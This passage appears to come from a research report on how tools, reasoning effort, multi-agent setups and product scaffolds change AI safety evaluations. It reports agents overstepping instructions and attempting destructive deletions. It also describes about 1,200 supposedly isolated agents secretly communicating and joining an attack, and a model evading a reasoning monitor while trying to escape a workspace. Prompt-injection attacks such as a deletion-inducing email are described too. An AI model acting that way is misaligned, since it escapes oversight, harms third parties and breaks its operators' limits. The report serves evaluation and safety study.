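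In the intermediate conditions, a system prompt written for an agent had small and inconsistent effects when no tools were included. Adding tool descriptions while telling the model to answer in ordinary prose produced 35 to 88 percent of the final drop. The range was 23 to 62 percent when the system prompt no longer told the model to call tools. Describing tools to a model can therefore be enough to weaken its refusals.

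Rodríguez and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity and could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, both with and without tools. At the same measured level of harmfulness, however, the models refused less often when they had tools. The safety training still worked, but it took a more blatantly harmful request to trigger a refusal. The size of the effect may partly reflect the method, because a model judged the chat replies while a program looked for tool calls, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could.

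In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) counted only requests that a model had already refused in chat, so that a generally lax model could not distort the comparison. Across five open-weight models, 10 to 52 percent of those requests led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. A better scaffold that got it to use tools more readily could make it more dangerous even if its willingness to comply with harmful requests stayed the same.

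Safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. They cut Gupta and colleagues' figure from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a similar sensitivity in six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the system prompt between neutral wording, safety reminders and encouragement to use tools moved the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. Even with the reminders, models made a forbidden call and then declined in their written reply in 219 cases, all of which would have passed a test that checked only the reply.

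Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a safeguard outside the model, a set of rules in the scaffold that checked each tool call and could block it. The rules reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls as often as before. Because this kind of protection is part of the scaffold, a developer who replaces the scaffold can lose the protection without changing the model's weights.

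*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models working with images refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. This was apparently in part because the accumulating tool results made the original request less prominent. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer partly restored the refusals.

### Longer reasoning

Increasing inference compute has had weaker and less consistent effects on refusal than adding tools has. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that reasoning did little to improve the decision to refuse or comply. A classifier trained on the model's internal state could largely predict that decision before any visible reasoning began, and later reasoning rarely reversed the model's initial leaning.

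Extra reasoning did help in a harder setting. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the pieces of a harmful objective through a long text, so the model had to assemble them before it could recognize the harm. At low reasoning effort, most of GPT-oss-120b's unsafe answers occurred because it assembled the pieces but did not recognize the result as harmful. Higher effort made this failure less common, especially in longer texts. The two findings are consistent if reasoning helps mainly when the harm is hard to spot. However, Gringras cites research on 13 models in which longer reasoning reduced safety, so developers cannot assume that raising the effort setting leaves safety unchanged.

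### Several agents

Agents can behave worse in a group than alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams met the business goals better but followed their rules of conduct less well. Transcripts suggest that agents working on a narrow part of a task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole task, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

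In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5 percent of hazardous tasks when it worked alone and 61.2 percent when it took orders from a more permissive agent. Presumably some of that increase comes from the other agent's permissiveness, so it would be smaller in a team of equally cautious agents. No defense closed the gap on its own, and some widened it. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) had more success with Claude models, the only ones it tested. Appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety document brought the team's conduct back to that of a single agent.

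The most striking case comes from a security evaluation, not a laboratory comparison. OpenAI ran it in July 2026 with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Together the agents reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The number of agents in a configuration and the channels between them can therefore matter as much as any tool, and the channels actually open may differ from those the developer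 intended. Wijk and colleagues had no matched set of agents working with the channel closed, and the agents ran on several models, so the investigation can't show how much of the behavior came from the channel and how much from the models or their tasks.

### What a check of capability alone would miss

Suppose a model refuses a fraction *r* of harmful requests and succeeds at a fraction *q* of those it attempts. The share of harmful requests that succeed is then

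*h* = (1 − *r*) × *q*

If the chemistry tutor in the earlier example gained a browser and its refusal rate fell from 95 to 75 percent while *q* stayed at 40 percent, harmful successes would rise from 2 to 10 percent of requests. A capability test would show no change, because it measures *q*. Elicitation often removes refusals on purpose, which makes such a test even less likely to detect the drop in refusals.

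A capability score can still be enough when a system almost always fails at the dangerous task. Since *h* can never exceed *q*, such a system is safe from this kind of misuse however rarely it refuses, provided that the evaluators measured *q* in the new configuration and with an adequate budget. If approval depends on the model declining to help, or on filters built for one product, the plan has to include retesting those protections after each change. The tests must have the new tools switched on and score the model's actions as well as its written replies. They should also include harmless requests, since Gringras's critic lowered BBQ scores by making models too cautious.

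A plan that measures only performance could even lead a developer to choose the wrong change. The teams of agents in Shen and colleagues' study did better work than single agents, so a developer following such a plan would have recorded the move to a team as an improvement.

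## Agent products built on existing models

Companies that turn a model into an agent product must choose its tools, permissions and protections. Some also publish a system card, which describes the product's safety tests and safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents, almost all of which rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, the developers had published no internal safety results, although some may have run unpublished tests.

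The table covers eight products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The last column gives the safety testing that the developer reported for the product itself at release.

| Product | Model | Further training | Main new affordances | Assessment of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | GPT-4o | Yes | Browser, by mouse and keyboard | System card; two dangerous-capability tests redone |
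| Deep research (February 2025) | Early o3 | Yes | Long web searches, Python | Full system card |
| Codex (May 2025) | o3 | Yes | Coding workspace without internet | Addendum to o3's card |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | New model in the o3 family | Yes | Visual browser, terminal, connected accounts | Full system card |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (October 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Browser and phone controls | Model card; no dangerous-capability assessment |
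| Atlas, agent mode (October 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | The user's own logged-in browser | None separate; OpenAI cited ChatGPT agent's card |
| Cowork (January 2026) | Claude, version not stated | None announced | Files in a folder the user picks | None announced |
| Claude in Chrome, general release (2026) | Several Claude models | None for this product alone | Browser actions without approval of each one | Tests against hidden instructions |

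The first five products are poor examples of gains without weight changes because their models were trained further, so a new ability or weakness could come from the new weights, the new tools or both. Cowork and Claude in Chrome are better examples, since Anthropic announced no special model for either.

### Operator's inherited ratings

OpenAI's Operator carried out tasks on the web, such as ordering groceries. OpenAI had used supervised examples and reinforcement learning to train GPT-4o to respond to browser screenshots with mouse and keyboard actions. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI kept GPT-4o's existing risk ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity, and redid only the two dangerous-capability tests that it thought computer use could plausibly affect. One covered the use of biological design tools and suppliers, and the other an agent's ability to acquire money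 and computing power on its own.

Operator completed 1 percent of the biological tasks, and OpenAI rated the risk low. The individual tasks are more informative than the total. In all ten attempts, Operator logged in to a DNA supplier's website and reached the page for uploading an order. It also found the genome of an Ebola virus in a public archive every time, but never reported the first 60 letters correctly because it misread or miscounted them on the screen. A scaffold that passed the page's text directly to the model might have prevented these errors without any training.

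The autonomy test had similar results. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10 percent of attempts, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed such failures to Operator's use of screenshots and a cursor. More detailed prompts raised Operator's success rate at one step, starting a server, from 0 to 90 percent. The rating stayed low because Operator still failed some of the main tasks almost every time.

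Other tests covered problems that GPT-4o could not have caused from a chat window. Without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors on 100 everyday tasks. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Having the model ask for confirmation before important actions cut this risk by about 90 percent. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email for the model to follow. On 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, the attack worked 62 percent of the time with no protection, 47 percent with warnings in the prompt and 23 percent against the final model.

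In March 2025, OpenAI opened Operator's model to outside developers, who could rewrite its system prompt and connect it to a whole computer. OpenAI announced no new training, so this release was closer than the original launch to a change in instructions and access alone. The company still listed several new risks: more ways around the model's refusals, greater damage from a successful prompt injection, and spam or fraud on a larger scale. Testers who attacked the new setup found that the existing safeguards helped but left room for mistakes and misuse.

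Two months later, OpenAI (2025) replaced GPT-4o with a version of o3 inside Operator, keeping the product's name and the same layers of protection, and described the switch in a short addendum. The version for outside developers stayed on GPT-4o, so for a time "Operator's model" meant two different sets of weights.

### Deep research and the trouble with browsing

OpenAI's deep research searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out about two months before the card for o3, the model family that deep research used. Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated a medium risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI also wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. Neither result shows how much browsing added, because the underlying model was also new and had no earlier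 assessment for comparison.

The privacy tests were more specific to the product, because an agent can gather a person's address, job and family ties from separate websites and reveal much more than any one page does. One outside tester used deep research to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI wrote new tests for personal data and new training examples against prompt injection. Before that training, text attacks succeeded 1.5 to 4 percent of the time and attacks involving images 5 to 19 percent. Afterwards, the highest rates were 0.5 percent for text and 2.6 percent for images. The scaffold also stopped the model from opening web addresses it had constructed itself, which an attacker could have used to send out stolen data.

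OpenAI also argued that deep research was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive and subject to low usage limits. Those constraints could change without any change to the model's weights, so OpenAI would have to make the argument again if it raised the limits.

Browsing also made the tests harder to interpret, because OpenAI's deep research model could find published solutions to hacking puzzles. Even when OpenAI counted the attempts that online solutions might have helped, the model stayed below the threshold for high cybersecurity risk.

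### How ChatGPT agent reached the "High" level

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's visual browser with deep research's long searches, and added a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In April 2025, OpenAI had placed o3 below High in every category, although o3 could already search the web and run Python. In July, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, as described in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

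It did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached the level. It reasoned that earlier models had already come close and each new release added a little, so a series of small steps could reach the level even if no single step looked important. A rule that compares each version only with the previous one would not detect this cumulative gain.

Tools played a part in the decision, but the evidence for their role is thin. It comes mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested a version of the agent without the usual refusals. The agent did about as well as o3 on tasks that gained little from consulting several sources, and better on tasks that gained a lot. SecureBio also picked ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If o3 had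 a 15 percent chance on each question, it would get four or more right in about 5 percent of runs, so the agent's score could be luck, though that is unlikely. Choosing questions that o3 tended to fail also favored the newer system.

Other biology results changed less. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments. It scored highest of the tested models at correcting laboratory protocols, but fell short of the median expert. On long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, both the agent and o3 with browsing scored above 20 percent at every stage. Browsing therefore seems to matter for this kind of work. The remaining difference between the agent and o3 could come from the combination of tools, longer searches or the further training, and OpenAI ran no test that would separate them.

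OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two quizzes, one on abrin (a plant toxin) and one on anthrax. The average abrin score was 44.7 percent without AI and 50.5 percent with ChatGPT agent. The average anthrax score was 37.8 percent without AI and 36.9 percent with the agent. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect. The agent's safeguards were also switched on, so the results reflect the protected product more than the model's underlying ability.

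An unplanned configuration change also affected SecureBio's work. Partway through, the agent apparently stopped making long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. It scored below o3 on the affected questions, which someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken for a weakness of the model.

ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 in cybersecurity and AI research. For the hacking puzzles, OpenAI relied on runs with browsing switched off, although users would have the browser.

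ChatGPT agent did worse than its predecessor, Operator with o3, on some safety tests. It refused 89 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, against 98 percent for Operator. It resisted 67 percent of attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data, against 75 percent. These tests covered only the model, and OpenAI added other protections around it. The company disabled ChatGPT's memory, restricted what the terminal could download, and paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. It also ran automated monitors for dangerous biology over all of the agent's traffic, including tool calls. Once OpenAI treated the agent as High, it based its case for release on these protections.

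### Releases without a new assessment

Three months later, OpenAI put the same agent into its web browser, Atlas, where it could act on sites the user was already logged in to. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said at the launch that sharing a browser with ChatGPT "poses an entirely new set of risks". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) describes some restrictions, such as a ban on downloading files or running code in the browser, and refers readers to the July system card for safety testing.

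That card had listed disabling memory as a protection against prompt injection. Atlas came with ChatGPT's memory built in and an optional record of the pages a user had visited. OpenAI did not explain whether agent mode could draw on these memories. The company has since discontinued Atlas.

Cowork is a clearer case of a new product around an existing model. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) introduced it as a way for non-programmers to use the foundations of Claude Code. Claude can read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses. VentureBeat reported that the team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Anthropic warned users about deleted files and prompt injection but announced no separate assessment. It gave no explicit reason for this in the announcement, though it did write that "These risks aren't new with Cowork".

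That is a fair description of the kinds of risk. But the users were new, and an office worker is less likely than a programmer to notice a dangerous command before approving it. Anthropic acknowledged that Cowork might be the first such tool a user had tried. Under the FDA's change plans, a move from expert users to the general public would by itself call for a new submission.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro further to operate browsers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), the company relied on the general safety tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and did extra work on prompt injection, harmful mistakes and leaks of sensitive information. It did not assess the new model under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Google's reason was that developers could use the model only through the computer use tool, so it considered the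 model's abilities limited to controlling browsers and phones.

This reason is weak, because a model with browser controls can reach almost anything that has a website. Operator reached a DNA supplier's order page using only browser controls. Google could have argued instead that its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro already covered any dangerous knowledge, but it would then have had to show that the further training made no difference.

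The restriction did not last. In *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Quiros (2026) announced that computer use was now built into Google's main Flash model and extended to desktop computers. Google had trained the model to resist prompt injection and offered business customers two optional safeguards, but the announcement contains no safety results. Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, also lists the tool for Gemini 4. Outside developers write the program that carries out the model's clicks, so Google cannot test every configuration in which the model will run.

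### Products that developers tested repeatedly

Repeated testing of OpenAI's coding agents has revealed both stronger capabilities and a safety problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes the first Codex model as a version of o3 with more training on programming, which worked in a sealed container without internet access. Later versions followed the same pattern with newer models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) reported significantly stronger cybersecurity skills in GPT-5.2-Codex. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026, OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deleting data, when a user had edited files during the task. It then trained the new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits. An evaluator would be unlikely to find this problem unless the test included a second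 person changing files in a shared workspace.

Claude in Chrome offers better evidence about changes outside the weights because Anthropic reported results with and without safeguards. In the August 2025 pilot, Anthropic tried 123 prompt injection attacks in 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In one case, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking.

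When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available in 2026, it no longer required users to approve every action. By default, a separate model, called a classifier, compared each action with the user's request and decided whether to approve it. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports tests of this arrangement against stronger attacks. Without added safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8 percent against Opus 5. With the classifier and with probes that scan web content for hidden instructions, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5.

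On this test, newer weights removed most of the weakness, and the scaffold removed nearly all the rest. The scaffold's effect also depended on its version, since the probes available in November 2025 had lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7 percent. The attacks came from testers working with Anthropic, and real attackers will adapt to the new defenses. These figures also don't measure what someone with harmful aims could do with the browser.

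### Whether each product needs its own assessment

One argument for assessing agent products separately from their models is that a product opens new routes for attackers. Anthropic noted that any web page, advertisement or embedded document a browser agent encounters may carry hidden instructions, and that the agent can take many actions an attacker could exploit. Staufer and colleagues add that safety depends on an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, so tests of the model alone leave much of it unexamined.

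The problem is greater when one company builds the agent and another supplies the model. HubSpot, for example, sells business agents that run on OpenAI models it cannot inspect. OpenAI, in turn, cannot foresee every way HubSpot's customers will use them. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, although security researchers had discovered several prompt injection flaws in 2025.

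However, developers increasingly test their models with tools before any product exists. In its cybersecurity analysis of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind considered what the model could do "if integrated into an AI system". If those tests already included tools as powerful as the product's, repeating them on the product may reveal little. ChatGPT agent, for example, matched o3 at hacking and research tasks. Full assessments also take a lot of skilled labor. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had 16 testers with relevant doctorates attack the biological safeguards, and it completed four rounds of attacks and repairs with AISI. The same testing for Cowork could have taken longer than building it.

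OpenAI's recent publications suggest that it now organizes this work mostly by model. In November 2026, the eight latest entries on its *Deployment safety* page included several GPT-6 cards and addenda, but none for an agent product. Those documents may cover agent tools, so the list does not show that OpenAI has stopped testing them.

The two sides are largely talking about different tests. A developer can reasonably carry over a dangerous-capability result if the earlier test gave the model at least the same tools and inference budget and the weights have not changed. Results on prompt injection, accidental damage and whether the agent asks for confirmation carry over much less well, because they depend on what the agent reads and what it can change.

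OpenAI divided the work roughly this way for Operator, but it reused GPT-4o's cybersecurity rating even though both the tools and the weights had changed. The new tests could be small because 100 everyday prompts were enough to reveal mistakes such as the email sent to the wrong recipient.

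## High reasoning-effort tiers of the same model

A reasoning-effort tier changes little besides how much inference compute a model uses, whereas an agent product usually changes the model's tools, instructions and permissions together. Customers get more computation on the same question by picking a setting or paying for a more expensive plan. Developers sell these tiers under names like Pro, Heavy, Deep Think, High and Max, and have not settled on whether a higher tier needs its own safety assessment.

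### What the higher settings do

The simplest kind of tier lets the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page lists five such settings, from low to max. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar effort control. Other tiers run several chains of reasoning in parallel and select or merge the results, as GPT-5 Pro did. OpenAI's Ultra mode, which ApX's *GPT-6 Astra Pro* dates to GPT-5.6, coordinates subagents. A longer chain changes only the budget, *b* in the earlier notation. Parallel attempts and subagents also change the control program, because some routine has to divide the work and choose among the answers.

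Outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's statement that two tiers share the same weights. OpenAI stated this explicitly for o3-pro. For GPT-6 Astra Pro, the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to AI models. Its page *GPT-6 Astra Pro* describes the same underlying model with its reasoning mode set to "pro". Tokens cost the same in both modes, but OpenRouter warns that a typical Pro request costs several times more because it uses far more tokens.

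Gemini 2.5 Deep Think almost certainly has different weights from Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as using more computation. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company gave Deep Think additional reinforcement learning and a curated collection of solved mathematics problems.

### Scores at different settings

The table compares results from smaller and larger amounts of inference compute with the same weights. The figures for FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks, come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, as reported by Digital Applied (2026). The ARC-AGI-3 scores are from Rodionov's baseline scaffold. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

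| Model and test | Less inference | More inference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, FrontierCode Diamond | About 11.5% (low) | 29.3% (xhigh), 30.9% (max) |
| GPT-5.5, FrontierCode Diamond | 5 to 6% | 5 to 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | 70.8% (second-highest setting) | 89.6% (highest setting) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% (one attempt) | 68.7% (any of four attempts) |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% (one attempt) | 99.2% (any of four attempts) |
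| GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench | 100% (lowest setting tested) | 100% (highest) |

Fable 5's score on FrontierCode Diamond nearly tripled between the lowest and highest effort settings, but the last step, from xhigh to max, added only 1.6 points. GPT-5.5 gained nothing on the same tasks. Astra's perfect ExploitBench score leaves no room to measure gains from higher effort. OpenAI also suspects that the model remembered some of the older flaws from its training data.

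Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, so even a single response at its limit of 128,000 tokens costs only $6.40, plus the charge for the input. Customers who can wait for batch processing pay half.

Effort can also change which of two models appears more capable. On ExploitGym, a harder test of writing attacks, the newer GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at similar token counts, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score, 30.3 percent against 22.1, by using many more tokens.

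### How OpenAI and Google assessed their 2025 tiers

OpenAI released o3-pro on June 10, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, expert reviewers preferred it to o3 in every category tested. It also beat o3 on academic tests, including when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts. Because o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, OpenAI referred readers to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* for safety information. That card had rated o3 below High.

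Commenters on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) later collected two objections to this. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that the term "system card" exists because the model is not the only thing that matters, and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment to save time, it should have said so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's results on the same charts as o3's. He had argued earlier, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that OpenAI's test data did not describe the versions of o1 and o1 pro that it sold.

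OpenAI's reason establishes that o3-pro had no knowledge that o3 lacked, but not that it would have had the same scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's own academic results suggest otherwise. A month after o3-pro's release, OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, partly because earlier models had already come close to the High threshold. A few extra points matter most when a model is already that close, though none of this shows that o3-pro crossed the threshold.

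OpenAI accepted much of this argument when it released GPT-5 that August. It judged the standard model's safety results to be "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and did not repeat most of the tests. It repeated the biology tests because the standard model was near the High threshold and parallel computation could raise its scores. OpenAI later followed a similar rule for GPT-5.5 Pro, testing it separately only where the extra computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

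Google, by contrast, ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Deep Think, citing "exceptional differences" between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored 34.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 60.7 percent on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 31.6 percent.

Deep Think reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google sets this threshold below its critical capability level, at which a model could help a poorly resourced attacker enough to substantially raise the chance of mass casualties. The finding rested largely on tests by 15 experts, eight of them from inside the company, who probed the model on specific attack scenarios. They estimated that at some stages it gave substantial help beyond what a web search provides. Google could not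 rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level itself, so it released the product with extra filters, monitoring and account bans.

Other risk areas changed less. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already triggered the cybersecurity alert, and Deep Think solved only 3 of the 13 hardest hacking challenges. Deep Think also performed about as well as 2.5 Pro on machine learning research tasks. If Google had relied on the standard model's card, it would have been roughly right about research automation but would have missed the warning about weapons.

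Because of the additional training, this case can't show how much of the change came from longer or parallel reasoning. The evaluators also tested a preliminary version with a slightly different prompt and serving setup from the one Google sold, though Google thought the differences were too small to matter. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that a slower version, which needed hours for the olympiad problems, went only to selected mathematicians and researchers.

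### The top tiers of late 2026

OpenAI ran some of its most important tests of GPT-6 Astra at a very high effort setting. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes trials in which the company's security experts had the model try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They ran it in Codex at Ultra effort with web access and up to 64 subagents, and gave it no technical advice. After 29 hours, it produced a working attack on a browser build that lacked some protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework.

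Customers on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans can also use Astra Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement. The system card includes no separate dangerous-capability results for Astra Pro. This omission matters little in cybersecurity, where a stronger tier could not have raised the rating. But Astra remained below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, so a better score in either area could change the safeguards that OpenAI's policy requires.

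More reasoning effort is likely to improve scores on some tests more than others. In one biology test, a model must predict which engineered virus shells will assemble properly, and the warning threshold is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529 and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol 0.534, so general ability seems to make little difference, and longer reasoning may not either. The test of debugging OpenAI's own research experiments is a better candidate for a retest in Pro mode. Astra scored 78 percent (32 of 41 bugs), clearly better than its predecessor but still below the threshold for High.

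Some of the tests already resemble a parallel tier. OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna on single answers in three of its four tests of laboratory knowledge, and on the consensus of 32 answers in the fourth. Only the fourth result gives some indication of what a voting system built on these models could do.

In late September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and have a time budget that guides how long they work. The company repeated several alignment tests with simulated budgets ranging from 4 minutes to a year. The budget made little difference to how often Astra tried to get around warnings, which it did in 15.0 to 17.2 percent of runs, compared with 17.4 percent at the maximum reasoning setting. But when OpenAI lengthened the sequence of jobs from five intervening tasks to ten, the share of runs in which the agent overstepped its instructions rose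 from 8.6 to 19.7 percent.

In its September 2026 card, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Effort is a separate control, and there is no Pro product that would need its own card. For the previous version, Mythos 5, Anthropic ran most capability benchmarks at maximum effort and averaged five runs.

### Whether a new tier should count as a change

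Mahajan and a co-author argued for separate assessment after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They had found an earlier case when they accidentally spent $6,000 running biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard version. Without tools, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3 percent on questions about scientific figures, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They estimated that the strongest available system for some biology tasks with dangerous uses had been on sale for two months without published safety tests.

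Mahajan and the co-author first treated GPT-5.4 Pro as a model. After readers corrected them, they described it as probably a scaffold that spends more inference compute, but kept their recommendation. They argued that the best system is meaningfully more capable than the bare model in areas relevant to catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI evidently agreed, since it charged much more for Pro and listed it separately. They thought Pro was very unlikely to enable a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters also covered it. They proposed that a team of one to three people at an existing organization test the strongest systems soon after release.

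One commenter defended OpenAI's practice, arguing that if the company has judged the underlying model safe to deploy even inside a malicious user's scaffold, OpenAI's own scaffold adds no new danger. As with agent products, this argument holds only if the original tests used a scaffold and budget at least as strong as Pro's. OpenAI describes its Astra results as a lower bound, since longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability.

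A rule that required a fresh assessment for every new tier would also need to define a tier, and product names are a poor basis for the definition because the thinking time behind them can change. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and unintentionally shortened Extended as well. It cut Standard again on February 3 and restored Extended the next day, all without changing the names. Reductions are of little concern for dangerous capabilities, but a developer could also raise the budget without changing the name, and a rule that applied only to new names would not cover the increase. A rule that covered every adjustment would have required three reviews in under four weeks. A workable rule would require a new assessment only when quantities such as tokens per request and the number of parallel attempts exceeded what the developer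 had tested.

### Testing once at the highest setting

A developer could avoid most of these disputes by testing the highest setting and treating everything below it as covered. For capability, this works if performance never falls as effort rises, which is usually but not always the case. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected an entry on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. The model had done best at high effort, not at max. Developers can address this by testing several settings and keeping the best result, as OpenAI did for Astra's launch scores. This adds relatively little cost because the lower settings use fewer tokens.

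Safe conduct has to be tested at more than one effort level, because results from one end of the range can be a poor guide to the other. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly escape a restricted workspace while doing ordinary programming, and had a monitor read its written reasoning. Astra evaded this monitor more often at lower effort, apparently because longer reasoning gave it more chances to mention the secret task. It never evaded a monitor that also saw its actions. But in another test, where OpenAI told the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning, some successful attacks at the highest settings contained no written reasoning.

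Models are also becoming more capable at low effort settings. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

Testing a model at the highest setting on sale can also understate what customers can achieve, because they can call it repeatedly. Suppose a Pro tier makes eight independent attempts at a task, each with a 5 percent chance of success, and always recognizes a correct answer. A developer that tested it with one call per task would measure a 34 percent success rate. A customer who sent the same request five times and could check the results would have 40 attempts and an 87 percent chance of success.

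An evaluator can partly address this by reporting pass@k, as OpenAI did with four attempts on SRE-Bench. If a tier only picks one answer from *k* attempts at the standard setting, its score can't exceed pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of the attempts succeeds. A tier that lets its attempts share partial results can exceed that limit, so it has to be tested directly.

Selecting the best of several answers matters most when users can't check the answers themselves. A tier that reliably picks the right laboratory protocol out of ten would help a novice more than ten separate calls would. Customers who try to build their own selection step also have less information to compare, because OpenAI's interface does not give them the model's full reasoning. This supports OpenAI's decision to repeat the biology tests for GPT-5 Pro rather than rely on results from the standard setting.

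Usage limits can narrow the gap between the tested setting and what a customer can assemble. Google relied on rate limits and filters to make harmful information harder to extract from Deep Think. Such limits would have to apply across accounts, since OpenAI expects some attackers to spread their work over several accounts and products.

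## Stronger performance found by outsiders after release

Customers have built configurations that score far above a released model's published results. The best-documented cases all involve ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the ARC Prize foundation designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is the set of games used in Rodionov's scaffold experiments.

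### GPT-4o in June 2024

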